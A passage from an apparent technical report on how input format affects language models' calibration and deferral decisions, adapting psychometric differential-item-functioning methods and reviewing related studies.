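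The prompts probably explain the difference between the two studies. In one, all ten wordings required a short answer, whereas the largest shift in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* came from adding that requirement. Once the instruction called for a short guess, moving to the full prompt shifted the AUROC gap by only 0.050. It is unknown whether switching from JSON to sentences is more like a mild paraphrase or a new instruction.

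Even when a method has a high robustness score, its confidence can vary enough to affect deferral. A method based on token probability scored 0.94 on science questions, so its confidence in an answer typically varied by about 0.06. A change of that size could move an application with a confidence of 0.78 below a deferral threshold of 0.75.

A method can also be robust because its confidence doesn't depend on the answer. The loan model with 90% confidence in everything would get a perfect robustness score. Xia and colleagues therefore also measured sensitivity, which is how much confidence changes when the meaning of the answer changes, and most methods scored poorly. One method, which predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly, had robustness scores of 0.98 and 0.97 but a sensitivity of zero.

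### Choices in the evaluator's own software

An evaluator's software can produce a calibration difference by itself. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five small open models on five sets of questions with five prompts each, and calculated token confidence in two ways. Raw confidence is the probability of the chosen answer among all possible tokens. Normalized confidence is that probability divided by the total probability of the permitted answers. If the permitted answers are "approve" and "decline", and a model gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05, its raw confidence in "approve" is 0.45 and its normalized confidence is 0.90.

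The two versions of the ECE differed by 0.149 on average over the 125 combinations. Part of that difference arose because the researchers' software used one rule to identify the model's answer when reading off its confidence and another when judging whether it was right. With a single rule, the average difference fell to 0.114, and the difference exceeded 0.20 in 18.4% of combinations. In a loan test, a record written in sentences might lead the model to begin its reply with "The applicant" more often. Raw confidence would then fall even if the balance between "approve" and "decline" stayed the same.

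Scoring errors affect measured calibration by changing measured accuracy. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked the models to reason before answering science questions, measured accuracy fell from 71–90% to 10–20%. Their scorer had checked for the answer's letter only at the start of the reply or of its last line. Under a more flexible rule, accuracy on the same replies was 47–71%. If a model writes "approve" when the input is JSON but "I would approve" when the input is in sentences, a strict scorer could similarly understate accuracy for the sentence inputs and so overstate the ECE.

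Missing values can also distort measurements of stated confidence. With one paraphrase of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence in less than 5% of its replies on three of the five question sets, though it usually gave one with other prompts. An ECE calculated from the few remaining replies would be based on an unusual sample. Input format can also affect how many replies are usable. In Kim and colleagues' table questions, 2.67% of replies were invalid when the table was in LaTeX and 0.09% when it was in CSV. Evaluators should therefore publish the share of readable replies for each format beside its ECE.

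The choice between kinds of confidence can matter more than any of this. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* tested 12 models with five styles of prompt. The AUROC of stated confidence averaged 0.358 for the smaller models and 0.448 for the larger ones, so wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones. For agreement among the five prompts, the averages were 0.661 and 0.772. The differences between methods were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the test had little chance of finding any. With six datasets and six pairs of methods, the smallest corrected p-value it could give was 0.1875, which is the value the paper reports. The paper also uses a version of the ECE that squares each gap, so its ECE figures can't be compared with those of the other studies. In the loan example, that version would quadruple from 0.01 to 0.04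 instead of doubling.

Response format also changes calibration. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024), models estimated from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. When GPT-4o mini wrote a probability instead of choosing a lettered answer, its ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.05, while its AUROC for separating high from low earners fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83. Most of the other models trained to follow instructions also became better calibrated. The records were the same in both cases, so the conclusions about calibration from a format test could depend on whether models answer with numbers or letters.

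### Calibration by table format

As of December 2026, no published study appears to report the ECE of a model's confidence, or its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers, separately for each table format. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* comes close. It tested models on the same questions with tables in Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV, but combined the four answers into a single agreement score.

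*LLM4CKD* (Kabir and Munira, 2026) compared two formats for the records of 284 people in Bangladesh, 112 of whom had early chronic kidney disease. The records were written either as lists, with entries such as "Anemia: No", or as short sentences. With all 24 features and one style of instruction, Mistral-7B had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on sick and on healthy people) of 0.56 with lists and 0.72 with sentences. Its calibration must also have differed between the formats, unless its confidence rose by a similar amount. The gap nearly disappeared when the records included only some of the features, with 0.77 for lists and 0.79 for sentences.

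Kabir and Munira also recorded the normalized probabilities of the two permitted answers and calculated Brier scores from them, but used these scores to test whether selecting features helped. The same probabilities would be enough to calculate mean confidence, ECE and AUROC for lists and for sentences, without running the models again.

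## Differential item functioning with input formats as groups

An evaluator cannot tell from average scores which records a model handles differently because of the format. Exam boards have a similar problem with questions. If pupils from one region do worse than others on a question about fractions, the question may be unfair to them, or they may know less about fractions. Test makers distinguish these explanations by comparing pupils who seem equally able. An evaluator can use the same method for formats, with some changes.

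### From exam questions to loan applications

*A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) describes how the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test maker, checks for differential item functioning (DIF). DIF occurs when people in different groups have about the same knowledge and skill but perform quite differently on a question. ETS usually uses total scores to judge who is equally able. Suppose 200 pupils from each of two regions got 30 of 40 questions right, but 60% of one group and 40% of the other answered question 12 correctly. Their total scores are the same, so question 12 needs a closer look.

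DIF does not prove that a question is unfair. In Zieky's example, women taking a nursing exam may find a question about breast cancer easier than equally able men do, but the question is fair if every nurse ought to know the answer. DIF between input formats can rarely be justified this way. For example, if two versions of a loan application state the same facts, the difference in format should not affect the decision.

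Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gives the general condition that DIF violates:

F(*x* | *w*, *v*) = F(*x* | *w*)

Here *x* is the response, *w* is the trait the test measures, *v* is the group, and F is the probability distribution of the response. Once the trait is known, the group must add no information about the response. The next table completes the earlier comparison between an exam and a format test.

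| Exam | Format test |
|---|---|
| question (item) | record, such as a loan application |
| test-taker | model |
| group | input format |
| right answer | deferral |
| ability | general tendency to defer |

Under this mapping, two models with the same general tendency to defer should be equally likely to refer application 7, even if one reads it as JSON and the other as sentences. This invariance may not hold for finer divisions of the formats. Meredith notes that a test can be invariant between the sexes but not when each sex is divided into age groups. Similarly, deferral could be invariant between JSON and sentences overall but not once the evaluator also separates the records by field order.

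### The Mantel-Haenszel method

*Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) applies a method that Mantel and Haenszel published in 1959 for studies of disease to exam questions. The procedure divides test-takers into bands of similar ability, compares the groups within each band, and combines the results.

Suppose 150 models read a set of applications as JSON and another 150 read them as sentences. The evaluator sorts the models into three bands by the total number of applications they referred, with 50 models per format in each band. These are the invented results for application 7. For the last two columns, the evaluator multiplies two counts and divides by 100, the number of models in the band.

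| Band | JSON: refer / decide | Sentences: refer / decide | JSON refer × sentences decide ÷ 100 | Sentences refer × JSON decide ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few referrals | 10 / 40 | 20 / 30 | 3 | 8 |
| Middle | 20 / 30 | 30 / 20 | 4 | 9 |
| Many referrals | 30 / 20 | 40 / 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Sum | | | 10 | 25 |

The common odds ratio α is the first sum divided by the second, 10/25 = 0.4. At the same level of general caution, the odds of referring application 7 are 0.4 times as high with JSON as with sentences, or 2.5 times as high with sentences as with JSON. ETS converts the ratio to its own scale of question difficulty:

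MH D-DIF = −2.35 × ln(α) = −2.35 × ln(0.4) ≈ 2.15

The positive sign means that the response, here a referral, is more common in the second group than in the first. ETS puts each question in one of three categories. Category A contains questions with an absolute value below 1 or a value not significantly different from zero. Category C contains those with an absolute value of at least 1.5 that is also significantly greater than 1, and category B contains the rest.

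Application 7 is on the border between categories B and C. Its value has a standard error of about 0.59, so it lies 1.94 standard errors above 1. That exceeds the 1.64 needed for category C on a one-sided 5% test but is just short of the 1.96 needed on a two-sided test. This is consistent with the finding in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) that the rule for category C often misses DIF even in large samples.

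The categories are also too lenient for a bank. A value of 1 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5, which would raise the chance of referral from 20% to almost 28%. ETS would treat any smaller difference as negligible, but a difference just under 1 could send loan officers nearly 80 more files per thousand similar applications. An evaluator should therefore set limits based on the bank's costs.

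The Mantel-Haenszel method works best when the effect is similar in every band. The odds ratios for the three bands in the table are 0.38, 0.44 and 0.38, so sentences raise the odds of referral about as much for bold models as for cautious ones. This is called uniform DIF. In non-uniform DIF, the effect depends on the trait. Suppose JSON produced 10, 25 and 40 referrals in the three bands, and sentences produced 20, 25 and 30. Sentences would then make bold models refer more often and cautious models less often. Both sums would be 17.25, giving a ratio of 1 and a value of zero, even though the format changed the referral rate by 20 percentage points in two of the three bands.

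### Separating the overall shift from the effects on single records

A logistic model states the possible effects explicitly. Let *f* be 0 for JSON and 1 for sentences. For model *i* and record *j*:

log-odds of deferral = θᵢ + δ*f* + *r*ⱼ + γⱼ*f*

The term θᵢ is the model's general tendency to defer, and *r*ⱼ is how readily the record leads to deferral in any format. The overall format shift δ applies to every record, while the record-by-format effect γⱼ is specific to record *j*. For a model with θ = −1 and a record with *r* = 0, the chance of deferral on JSON is 27%. An overall shift of 0.4 raises it to 35% on sentences, and a record-by-format effect of 1 then raises it to 60%. To allow for non-uniform DIF, the evaluator adds a term that lets the format effect vary with θ.

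The data cannot determine δ and the γⱼ separately. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) explain the problem for human groups in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*. If an analyst adds a constant to the difference between the groups and subtracts a matching amount from every item's effect, the model predicts the same responses. The next table shows the same ambiguity for five invented applications. The second column contains the total effect of sentences on the log-odds of referral, and the columns after it show three ways to divide that effect between δ and the γⱼ.

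| Application | Total effect | γ if application 1 is the anchor (δ = 0.4) | γ if application 5 is the anchor (δ = 1.4) | γ if the effects average zero (δ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.4 each | 0 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 1.4 | +1.0 | 0 | +0.8 |

An anchor item is one the analyst assumes has no DIF, so its γ is set to zero and the other items' γs are measured relative to it. Only application 5 looks unusual when application 1 is the anchor, but the other four all look unusual when application 5 is. A bad anchor can therefore make the wrong records look unusual, and Chen and colleagues warn that it leads to both false alarms and missed DIF.

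Without a trustworthy anchor, an analyst can assume that most items have no DIF and choose the division that gives the most items zero DIF. Chen and colleagues show that this division is unique if fewer than half of the items have DIF. In the example, it gives the same answer as using application 1 as the anchor. The assumption is reasonable for a professionally edited exam, but less so for formats, because converting records to sentences rewrites every one of them.

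The content of the records may suggest an anchor. Suppose applications 1 to 4 are complete, but application 5 lacks the number of years in the job, which appears as "unknown" in the sentences and as a null in the JSON. The complete applications are then natural anchors, and the effect of 1.0 measures how much more the format matters when that value is missing. However, the anchors must be applications that at least some models refer, because an application that every model approves in both formats provides no information about the shift.

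Some conclusions do not depend on the anchor. In every column, the effect on application 5 is 1.0 greater than the effect on the others. When the same models read both formats, the total effects, which determine what happens to each applicant, also do not depend on the anchor. The anchor matters mainly for describing the result as a general shift with a few exceptions.

The closest human parallel is the PISA test of 15-year-olds, which moved from paper to computers in 2015. *The PISA 2015 Field Trial Mode-Effect Study* (OECD, 2016) reports a trial that randomly assigned students to paper or computer versions of the same questions. The analysts compared a model with one constant shift for all questions, one with a separate shift for each question, and one that also let the effect differ between students. In science, separate shifts lowered the BIC, a measure of misfit that penalizes extra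 parameters, by about 15,300. Letting the effect differ between students lowered it by only another 3,800, which the OECD did not consider an appreciable improvement. Most questions behaved alike in both versions, and the correlation between their difficulties on paper and on computer was 0.94.

A correlation between formats cannot reveal an overall shift in difficulty, because it stays the same when every question becomes equally harder. According to Save Our Schools' *Caution Needed in Interpreting PISA 2015 Results*, a study of the trial found that German students using computers scored 22 points lower on average than those using paper, while the gap was 15 points for Irish students and 11 for Swedish students. The German gap corresponds to more than six months of schooling. The OECD adjusted the 2015 results for the change of medium, but the trial shows why an evaluator should not rely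 on a high correlation between formats.

Differences between test-takers may matter more for language models than they did for PISA students. Zhang, Ye and Zha found that replacing arrays with JSON helped some models much more than others. A format test with several models should therefore give each model its own shift, δᵢ, rather than a common δ. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* (2026), a dissertation that treats prompt configurations as groups, similarly argues that these configurations change both the difficulty of a task and the capability of the model.

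### Why matching can hide a format effect

DIF methods are designed to ignore overall differences between groups, so they can miss a format's most important effect. Suppose four models read 30 applications, all equally hard to decide, and presenting the applications as sentences doubles every model's odds of referring each one. A DIF method could miss this effect because it is the same for every application.

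| Model | Referrals with JSON | Referrals with sentences |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 15 |
| C | 15 | 20 |
| D | 20 | 24 |

An evaluator who matches models by their total within each format will compare model A on sentences with model B on JSON, because each referred 10 applications. Both have a one-in-three chance of referring any given application, so the comparison shows no difference. The same happens with B on sentences and C on JSON, at 15 referrals each, and with C on sentences and D on JSON, at 20 each. No application shows DIF, although the four models together made 69 referrals with sentences and only 51 with JSON.

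This behaviour is intended when the groups are people. Halpin explains in *Part 2* of a workshop on the subject that psychometricians call a real difference in the trait "impact" and try to keep it separate from DIF. If one region's pupils have had better teaching, their exam scores should reflect it. But models A to D are the same models in both columns and read the same facts, so their extra referrals on sentences can come only from the format. The overall shift is therefore itself a failure of invariance.

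If a model has a separate tendency to defer for each format, matching within each format is correct, and the absence of DIF means that the applications behave consistently relative to each tendency. The deferral rate would still depend on the format. Showing that deferral does not depend on the format therefore requires two tests, one for an overall shift and one for effects on particular applications.

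In the worked example, the evaluator formed the bands from totals within each format, so the ratio of 2.5 for application 7 measures roughly how much more sentences affect it than they affect a typical application. If sentences double the odds of referral for a typical application, a given model's odds of referring application 7 are about five times as high with sentences as with JSON.

ETS's usual safeguard does not solve this problem. Zieky explains that ETS runs a preliminary analysis, removes suspicious questions from the matching score, and then matches people again. In the example with four models, no application looks suspicious, so there is nothing to remove. The safeguard also has limits for effects on single records. Zwick found that it improves detection when DIF runs mostly in one direction but can make detection worse when DIF runs in both directions. DIF may run in both directions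 when a format raises deferral on some records and lowers it on others. Zwick still recommends the safeguard when the likely pattern is unknown.

Adding more applications doesn't help either. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, notes that an irrelevant influence shared by many items biases the estimate of the trait and does not average out in a longer test. The chapter adds that an evaluator can control such an influence if it is observable. Input format is easy to control because the evaluator chooses it. Matching every model by its JSON total, whichever format it is reading, would make the overall shift visible again.

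### Matching each model with itself

Since the same model can read both versions of a record, the evaluator can make every model its own band. Each band then contains two responses, one to JSON and one to sentences. If the model refers the application in both formats or decides it in both, one factor in each product of the Mantel-Haenszel formula is zero, and the band contributes nothing. Only the discordant pairs are left. Let *b* be the number of models that refer the application only in JSON, and *c* the number that refer it only in sentences. Each discordant pair adds 1 × 1 ÷ 2 to one of the two sums, so

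α = (*b*/2) / (*c*/2) = *b*/*c*

The McNemar test, a standard test for paired yes/no data, uses the same two counts. Suppose 150 models read application 7 in both formats, and 10 refer it only when it is in JSON while 50 refer it only when it is in sentences. The ratio is 10/50 = 0.2, the fivefold total effect from the previous example.

The logistic model explains why pairing recovers the total effect. If a model's two responses are independent apart from the terms in the formula, the ratio of the two kinds of discordant pair is

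P(refer in JSON only) / P(refer in sentences only) = e^−(δ + γⱼ)

The model's tendency θᵢ and the record effect *r*ⱼ cancel out, so the evaluator doesn't need to estimate them. Pairing also removes a weakness that Zieky sees in total scores. On a mathematics test with many algebra questions and few on geometry, pupils with equal totals may differ in their knowledge of geometry, so a fair geometry question can show DIF. Pairing compares a model with itself, so its knowledge is the same in both formats.

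The ratio measures the direction of the changes, not their number. Of the ten invented applications near the start, two moved into the referral pile and two moved out, so the ratio is 2/2 = 1 even though four applications moved. An evaluator should therefore publish both counts.

Pairing also affects the standard error. The value of 0.59 in the worked example assumes that different models read each format. The notes for *aiDIF*, a software package that compares human and automated scoring, discuss a similar case in which both score the same answers. The two sets of results are usually positively correlated, so treating them as independent overstates the uncertainty of the difference.

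### Few models, and often only one

DIF analysis was designed for large groups of separate people. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, say it needs at least hundreds of test-takers in each group for every item, and they excluded exam questions with fewer than 100. The format experiments described so far involved far fewer models, and some were derived from others in the same experiment.

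In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic, and warned that models from one developer share training methods and so are not independent test-takers. If ten related models all refer application 7 only when it is written in sentences, the evaluator may have observed one quirk ten times. Treating the models as independent would understate the uncertainty, whereas ignoring the pairing tends to overstate it.

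Meredith's framework also differs because its groups are subpopulations selected from a larger population, and Meredith assumes, to avoid trivial cases, that the trait is related to the basis for selection. With formats, the evaluator can make the two unrelated by giving every model every format, so a fair comparison doesn't require matching. If the 300 models in the worked example had been assigned to formats at random, the totals of 60 referrals in JSON and 90 in sentences would be fair evidence of an effect on application 7 even without matching.

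A bank with one model has only one test-taker, and so a single value of θ. Sending the same request 100 times gives a more precise estimate of how likely that model is to refer that application, but it does not add test-takers. Borrowing record effects from other models is also risky. Sühr and colleagues stress that a test's items are calibrated for a particular population, and estimates from a dozen small open models may not apply to a large commercial one.

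The bank can still use pairs if it tests one model on many records instead of many models on one record. Suppose its model reads 1,000 applications in both formats and refers 60 only in JSON and 150 only in sentences. The ratio of 60 to 150, or 0.4, describes the model's overall shift between formats. The bank can look for more specific effects by grouping the applications by content.

| Applications | Referred only in JSON | Referred only in sentences | Ratio |
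|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Missing a value | 20 | 90 | 0.22 |
| All | 60 | 150 | 0.40 |

The effect is much stronger for applications with a missing value, which suggests that the bank should check how each format represents missing values. To measure the effect on a single application, the bank has to send that application repeatedly in each format. If the model refers it in 30 of 100 attempts with JSON and in 50 of 100 with sentences, the odds of referral are about 2.3 times as high with sentences. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of a general trait.

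### Confidence scores

A confidence is not a yes/no response, but similar methods exist for exam questions with several possible marks. Thayer and Zwick (1994), in *Evaluation of the Magnitude of Differential Item Functioning in Polytomous Items*, discuss an extension of the Mantel-Haenszel test to ordered scores, which would suit a model that states only a few values such as 80%, 90% and 95%. Maeda and Lu use the standardized mean difference, which compares the average score of the two groups in each band and weights the bands by the size of the second group:

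SMD = Σ_k *w*_k × (mean in sentences_k − mean in JSON_k)

Here *w*_k is the proportion of the models reading sentences that are in band *k*. Suppose average confidence in the decision on application 7 is 0.90, 0.84 and 0.78 in the three bands with JSON, and 0.06 lower in each band with sentences. The SMD is then −0.06. The effect size is the SMD divided by the standard deviation of the confidences. On Maeda and Lu's scale, it is negligible below 0.17 in magnitude and large from 0.25, if it is statistically significant. In this example, the effect size is −0.30 (large) if the standard deviation is 0.20, and −0.20 (intermediate) if it is 0.30. Neither label shows how many applications would cross a bank's deferral threshold.

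The warning about matching also applies here. If the evaluator forms the bands from each model's average confidence within a format, the comparison won't show an overall drop in confidence between formats. Comparing each model's confidence across the two formats avoids this.

Even Meredith's weaker version of invariance requires the variance of the scores, as well as the mean, to be the same in each group at a given level of the trait. Suppose a model always gives 80% confidence on an application in JSON, but alternates between 70% and 90% when the evaluator re-sends it in sentences. The average is 80% in both formats. If applications with confidence below 75% are referred, this one is never referred in JSON but is referred half the time in sentences.

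Calibration concerns whether answers are right, so the evaluator can match answers by their confidence and use "right" instead of "defers" as the response. The comparison then tests whether answers with 90% confidence are right equally often in both formats. In the earlier example, they were right 80% of the time with JSON and 70% with sentences. The odds ratio is (0.80 × 0.30)/(0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 1.71, and the MH D-DIF is about −1.27, which would be category B in a large enough sample.

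Matching on confidence doesn't hide an overall shift in this case. If sentences lower every confidence by ten points without changing any answers, the answers at 80% confidence in sentences are those that were at 90% in JSON. They will usually be right more often than the answers at 80% in JSON, and the comparison will show the difference. But a model that is right only 70% of the time at 90% confidence in both formats would pass, because the test checks only whether calibration is the same across formats. A model can also pass while its deferral rate changes. If sentences make the applications harder and its confidence falls by the right amount, its calibration is unchanged, but more applications fall below the threshold.

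## What tests of measurement invariance have found in language models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a DIF analysis that compares input formats of the same record. The closest studies group responses by prompt, by the company that built the model, by language, or by whether a person or a chatbot answered. They provide only indirect evidence about input format, but they indicate roughly how common item-specific effects are and which analysis choices can create or hide them.

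### Prompt configurations as groups

*Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* comes closest in method. Its framework, PrismEval, treats each prompt configuration as a group. A configuration is one combination of choices, such as the wording of the instruction and the order and labels of the answers. The dissertation uses answers from five open-weight models under 6,005 configurations, taken from DOVE, a dataset that repeats benchmark questions with many variations of the prompt.

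Standard DIF methods can't handle so many groups. Suppose an evaluator tests 200 loan applications in seven formats, three field orders and five wordings of the instruction. That makes 105 configurations, and a separate effect for every application in every configuration would mean estimating 21,000 numbers. PrismEval instead estimates a general effect for each prompt variable and treats whatever is left over as random. A simplified version for deferral would be:

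log-odds of deferral = θᵢ + *r*ⱼ + format effect + order effect + wording effect + *u*_jg

As before, θᵢ is the model's tendency to defer and *r*ⱼ is how readily the application leads to deferral. With one level of each variable as the baseline, the three general effects need only 6 + 2 + 4 = 12 numbers. The random item effect *u*_jg is the remainder for application *j* in configuration *g*. It averages zero, and the evaluator estimates its spread instead of each value. A wide spread for one application means particular combinations of choices affect that application in ways the general effects do not explain.

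The models' scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were consistently more sensitive than others. Only a small set of tasks changed in difficulty independently of the rest, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in those tasks. If input formats affect scores in the same way, a bank could predict most of the effect of a new format from a general shift for its model, then check the ambiguous applications individually. This would also support Chen and colleagues' assumption that most items have no DIF. But the dissertation analyzed right and wrong answers rather than deferrals, and it tested only five models, so its findings may not hold for others.

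Other evidence also suggests caution about applying effects found in one model to another. In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash graded 153 undergraduate essays with 27 versions of the prompt. The prompt affected the grades considerably, but its effects differed strikingly between the models.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) instead treats the prompt variations as items and the quality of the judged text as the trait. In the loan test, the seven formats would then be seven questions about one application, and disagreement among the answers would show how unreliable the model's judgement of that application is. This could help a bank decide which applications need human review, but it would not reveal a shift that affects every application.

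### Refusal is more than one trait

Stewart and colleagues analysed refusal, which is the closest outcome to abstention among these studies. They used the results of 81 models on 398 items from HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to elicit harmful content. A model passed an item only if two other language models both gave its reply the top safety score. The groups compared were OpenAI's models and Anthropic's.

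The researchers estimated each model's general ability to refuse, sorted the models into three bands, and applied the Mantel-Haenszel method to each item. Testing each of the 398 items at the 5% level would flag about 20 by chance. They therefore simulated 5,000 sets of responses in which the developer made no difference and recorded the largest statistic in each set. They set their strict cutoff at the value that only 5% of those maxima exceeded.

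They then repeated the analysis after matching models on their refusals of the same type of item. The three types were direct requests (199 items), requests set in a longer context (99), and requests to reproduce copyrighted text (100).

| Models matched on | Items above their own 5% cutoff | Items above the strict cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| All 398 items | 94 | 13 |
| Items of the same type | 50 | 1 |

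Mixing the types can produce flags, as an example with two invented models shows. Model A refuses 90 of 100 direct requests and 50 of 100 copyright requests, and model B refuses 70 of each. Both refuse 140 of 200, so an evaluator who matches on the total will treat them as equally inclined to refuse. Compared with B, A will then seem too lenient on copyright requests and too strict on direct requests. If one developer's models resemble A and another's resemble B, many items will show DIF, although the real difference is in how often each developer's models refuse each type of request.

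HarmBench responses seem to reflect more than one trait. A statistical model with a separate trait for each type of item predicted responses not used to fit it better than the best one-trait model did, with a log-loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.258 compared with 0.322. The tendency to refuse direct requests correlated at 0.785 with the tendency to refuse contextual requests, but at only 0.451 with the tendency to refuse copyright requests. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a language model has memorized, not on whether it classifies the request as harmful.

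The developers' models may still behave differently even though the strict flags disappeared. Matching on copyright items removes any general difference in how two developers' models handle copyright, just as matching within a format removes an overall format shift. Fifty items still exceeded their own cutoffs, compared with the 20 expected by chance, although similarities among one developer's models may have inflated that number. The researchers also compared 48 closed models, which passed 78% of items, with 33 open ones, which passed 51%. They found no strict flags because the matching had removed even that large a difference.

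Deferral could also combine several traits. A model might refer a loan application because a value is missing, because the figures contradict each other, or because the case is borderline. Suppose that presenting the applications as sentences leads the model to refer 20 more incomplete applications and 20 fewer borderline ones. The total stays the same, and an analysis that matches on the total might flag 40 unusual applications instead of two simple shifts. An evaluator should therefore estimate the format shift separately for each reason for referral, using categories chosen before looking at the results.

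*Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of the methods, recommends repeating an analysis with different anchors and matching variables. It advises particular care when the set of flagged items changes, as it did here. Small effects in the same direction also deserve attention, because they can add up in a total even if each is too small to flag.

### What translation changes

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, found far more item-specific effects. Their design resembles a format test because the same models answered the same questions in every language. They gave 102 models the 250 school mathematics problems of MGSM in 11 languages. They also gave 103 models 400 questions from Global MMLU, a general knowledge test, in seven languages. All were open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

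For each language, the researchers estimated the difficulty *b*ⱼ of each question from a model in which the log-odds of a right answer are θᵢ − *b*ⱼ. They ranked the questions by difficulty and chose the quarter whose ranks varied least between languages as anchors. For MGSM, this gave 63 anchors and left 187 questions to test. The anchors put English and the other language on the same scale. If the anchors are on average 0.8 harder in Swahili than in English and another question is 2.0 harder, that question's specific shift is 1.2.

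On average, 48.3% of the tested mathematics problems and 31.8% of the tested knowledge questions had a significant shift relative to English. The average for the knowledge questions depends heavily on Swahili.

| Language of Global MMLU | Questions with DIF relative to English |
|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.0% |
| French | 22.4% |
| German | 25.3% |
| Chinese | 26.1% |
| Japanese | 26.6% |
| Swahili | 69.1% |

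Without Swahili, the average would be 24.3%. Across both tests, for a model whose ability matched a question's difficulty, the question's shift changed the probability of a right answer by about 22 percentage points on average, and by about 38 points for the flagged questions.

These percentages exclude the anchors, which the researchers selected for their stability. If none of the anchors has DIF, the 48.3% corresponds to about 90 of all 250 mathematics problems, or 36%. The choice of anchors is also questionable, because a problem that nearly every model solves in every language can keep a stable rank while providing little information about how the two scales relate.

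Similar difficulty rankings did not rule out differential item functioning (DIF). Science questions kept a more consistent order of difficulty across languages than other questions, yet the science, technology, engineering and mathematics category had the highest DIF rate, at 45.1%, compared with 23.5% for the humanities. When difficulties are widely spread, a question can become much harder without passing many others in the ranking. Similarly, the ranking of loan applications by how often models refer them could be almost identical in two formats, even if the formats affect particular applications very differently.

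Translation probably changes more than serialization. It replaces nearly every word, can introduce errors or unfamiliar phrasing, and moves the task into a language the model may have been trained on much less. Serialization can leave every name and value unchanged. In the PISA trial, where only the medium changed, the correlation between question difficulties was 0.94, while the rank correlation between pairs of languages on MGSM averaged 0.50. A format test may therefore find fewer shifts than Dhar and colleagues did. Their figures are not an upper limit, however, because serialization can also change things that translation usually preserves, such as the distance between a name and its value.

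### Humans, chatbots and false flags

PrismEval flagged few tasks as shifting, while Dhar and colleagues flagged many questions. They used different methods, so part of the contrast may come from how easily each method flags an item. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) checked directly for false flags. They compared students with six chatbots on a 22-question chemistry test and on the 40 mathematical questions of a university entrance exam. Each chatbot took each test 20 times, and the researchers matched respondents by their score on all the other questions.

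As a check, they replaced the chatbots with random samples of students in 50 placebo datasets for each test. Both groups then consisted of students, so any flag was false. They ran the Mantel-Haenszel method and a logistic regression, which can also detect non-uniform DIF.

| Test | Method | Questions flagged, chatbots and students | Average false flags per placebo dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry (22 questions) | Mantel-Haenszel | 17 | 0.6 |
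| Chemistry | logistic | 10 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Entrance exam (40 questions) | Mantel-Haenszel | 29 | 1.3 |
| Entrance exam | logistic | 10 | 0 |

Zeinfeld and colleagues conclude that the Mantel-Haenszel method is too noisy to use alone, because its false flags were spread over many questions. But it produced fewer false flags than expected from a 5% test, which would average about 1.1 per dataset in chemistry and 2 on the entrance exam. In chemistry, the logistic method produced at least as many false flags as Mantel-Haenszel, but most were on three questions that barely distinguished strong students from weak ones. The researchers therefore recommend removing such questions and then using the logistic method.

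The placebo samples may still understate the noise in the real comparison. They contained different students, whereas the chatbot group contained 20 attempts by each of six systems, and a system is likely to repeat its mistakes across attempts. A placebo for a format test should preserve this repetition, for example by sending the same JSON request twice and comparing the two sets of replies as if they came from different formats.

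The two methods also gave opposite directions for all 20 questions that the logistic method flagged. On chemistry question 6, 92% of students and 48% of chatbot attempts were right, although the two groups had similar overall scores. The logistic method indicated a chatbot disadvantage on this question, but the Mantel-Haenszel list shows an advantage. A reversed sign somewhere in the analysis would explain this disagreement better than a real difference between the methods. An evaluator can catch such an error by comparing each flag with the raw rates.

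Input format may explain part of the difference between the chatbots and the students. The chatbots received each test as a PDF with figures, and two chemistry experts noted that questions 6 and 7, on which the chatbots did worse than matched students, required interpreting diagrams or symbols. The chatbots may have understood the chemistry but misread the figures. The study cannot distinguish this from a failure to understand the chemistry, because each question appeared in only one form.

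### Comparing prompt effects with the intended signal

A statistically significant format effect may still be small compared with the differences that a test is meant to measure. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, measured both on the same scale. They asked 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to answer personality questionnaires while playing one of five personas. They wrote each persona description, instruction, questionnaire item and set of answer symbols in five equivalent ways, which, combined with the five personas, gives 5⁵ = 3,125 prompts for each item.

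The researchers used the 1-Wasserstein distance to measure how much the answer probabilities changed between prompts. It takes into account both how much probability has to move and how far. If a model always chooses 3 under one prompt but splits evenly between 3 and 4 under another, the distance is 0.5. On a questionnaire with a five-point scale, the answer probabilities for prompts with the same meaning differed by 0.50 to 1.05 points on average, depending on the model. In most models, changes to the instruction and the answer symbols had larger effects than paraphrases of the persona or the item.

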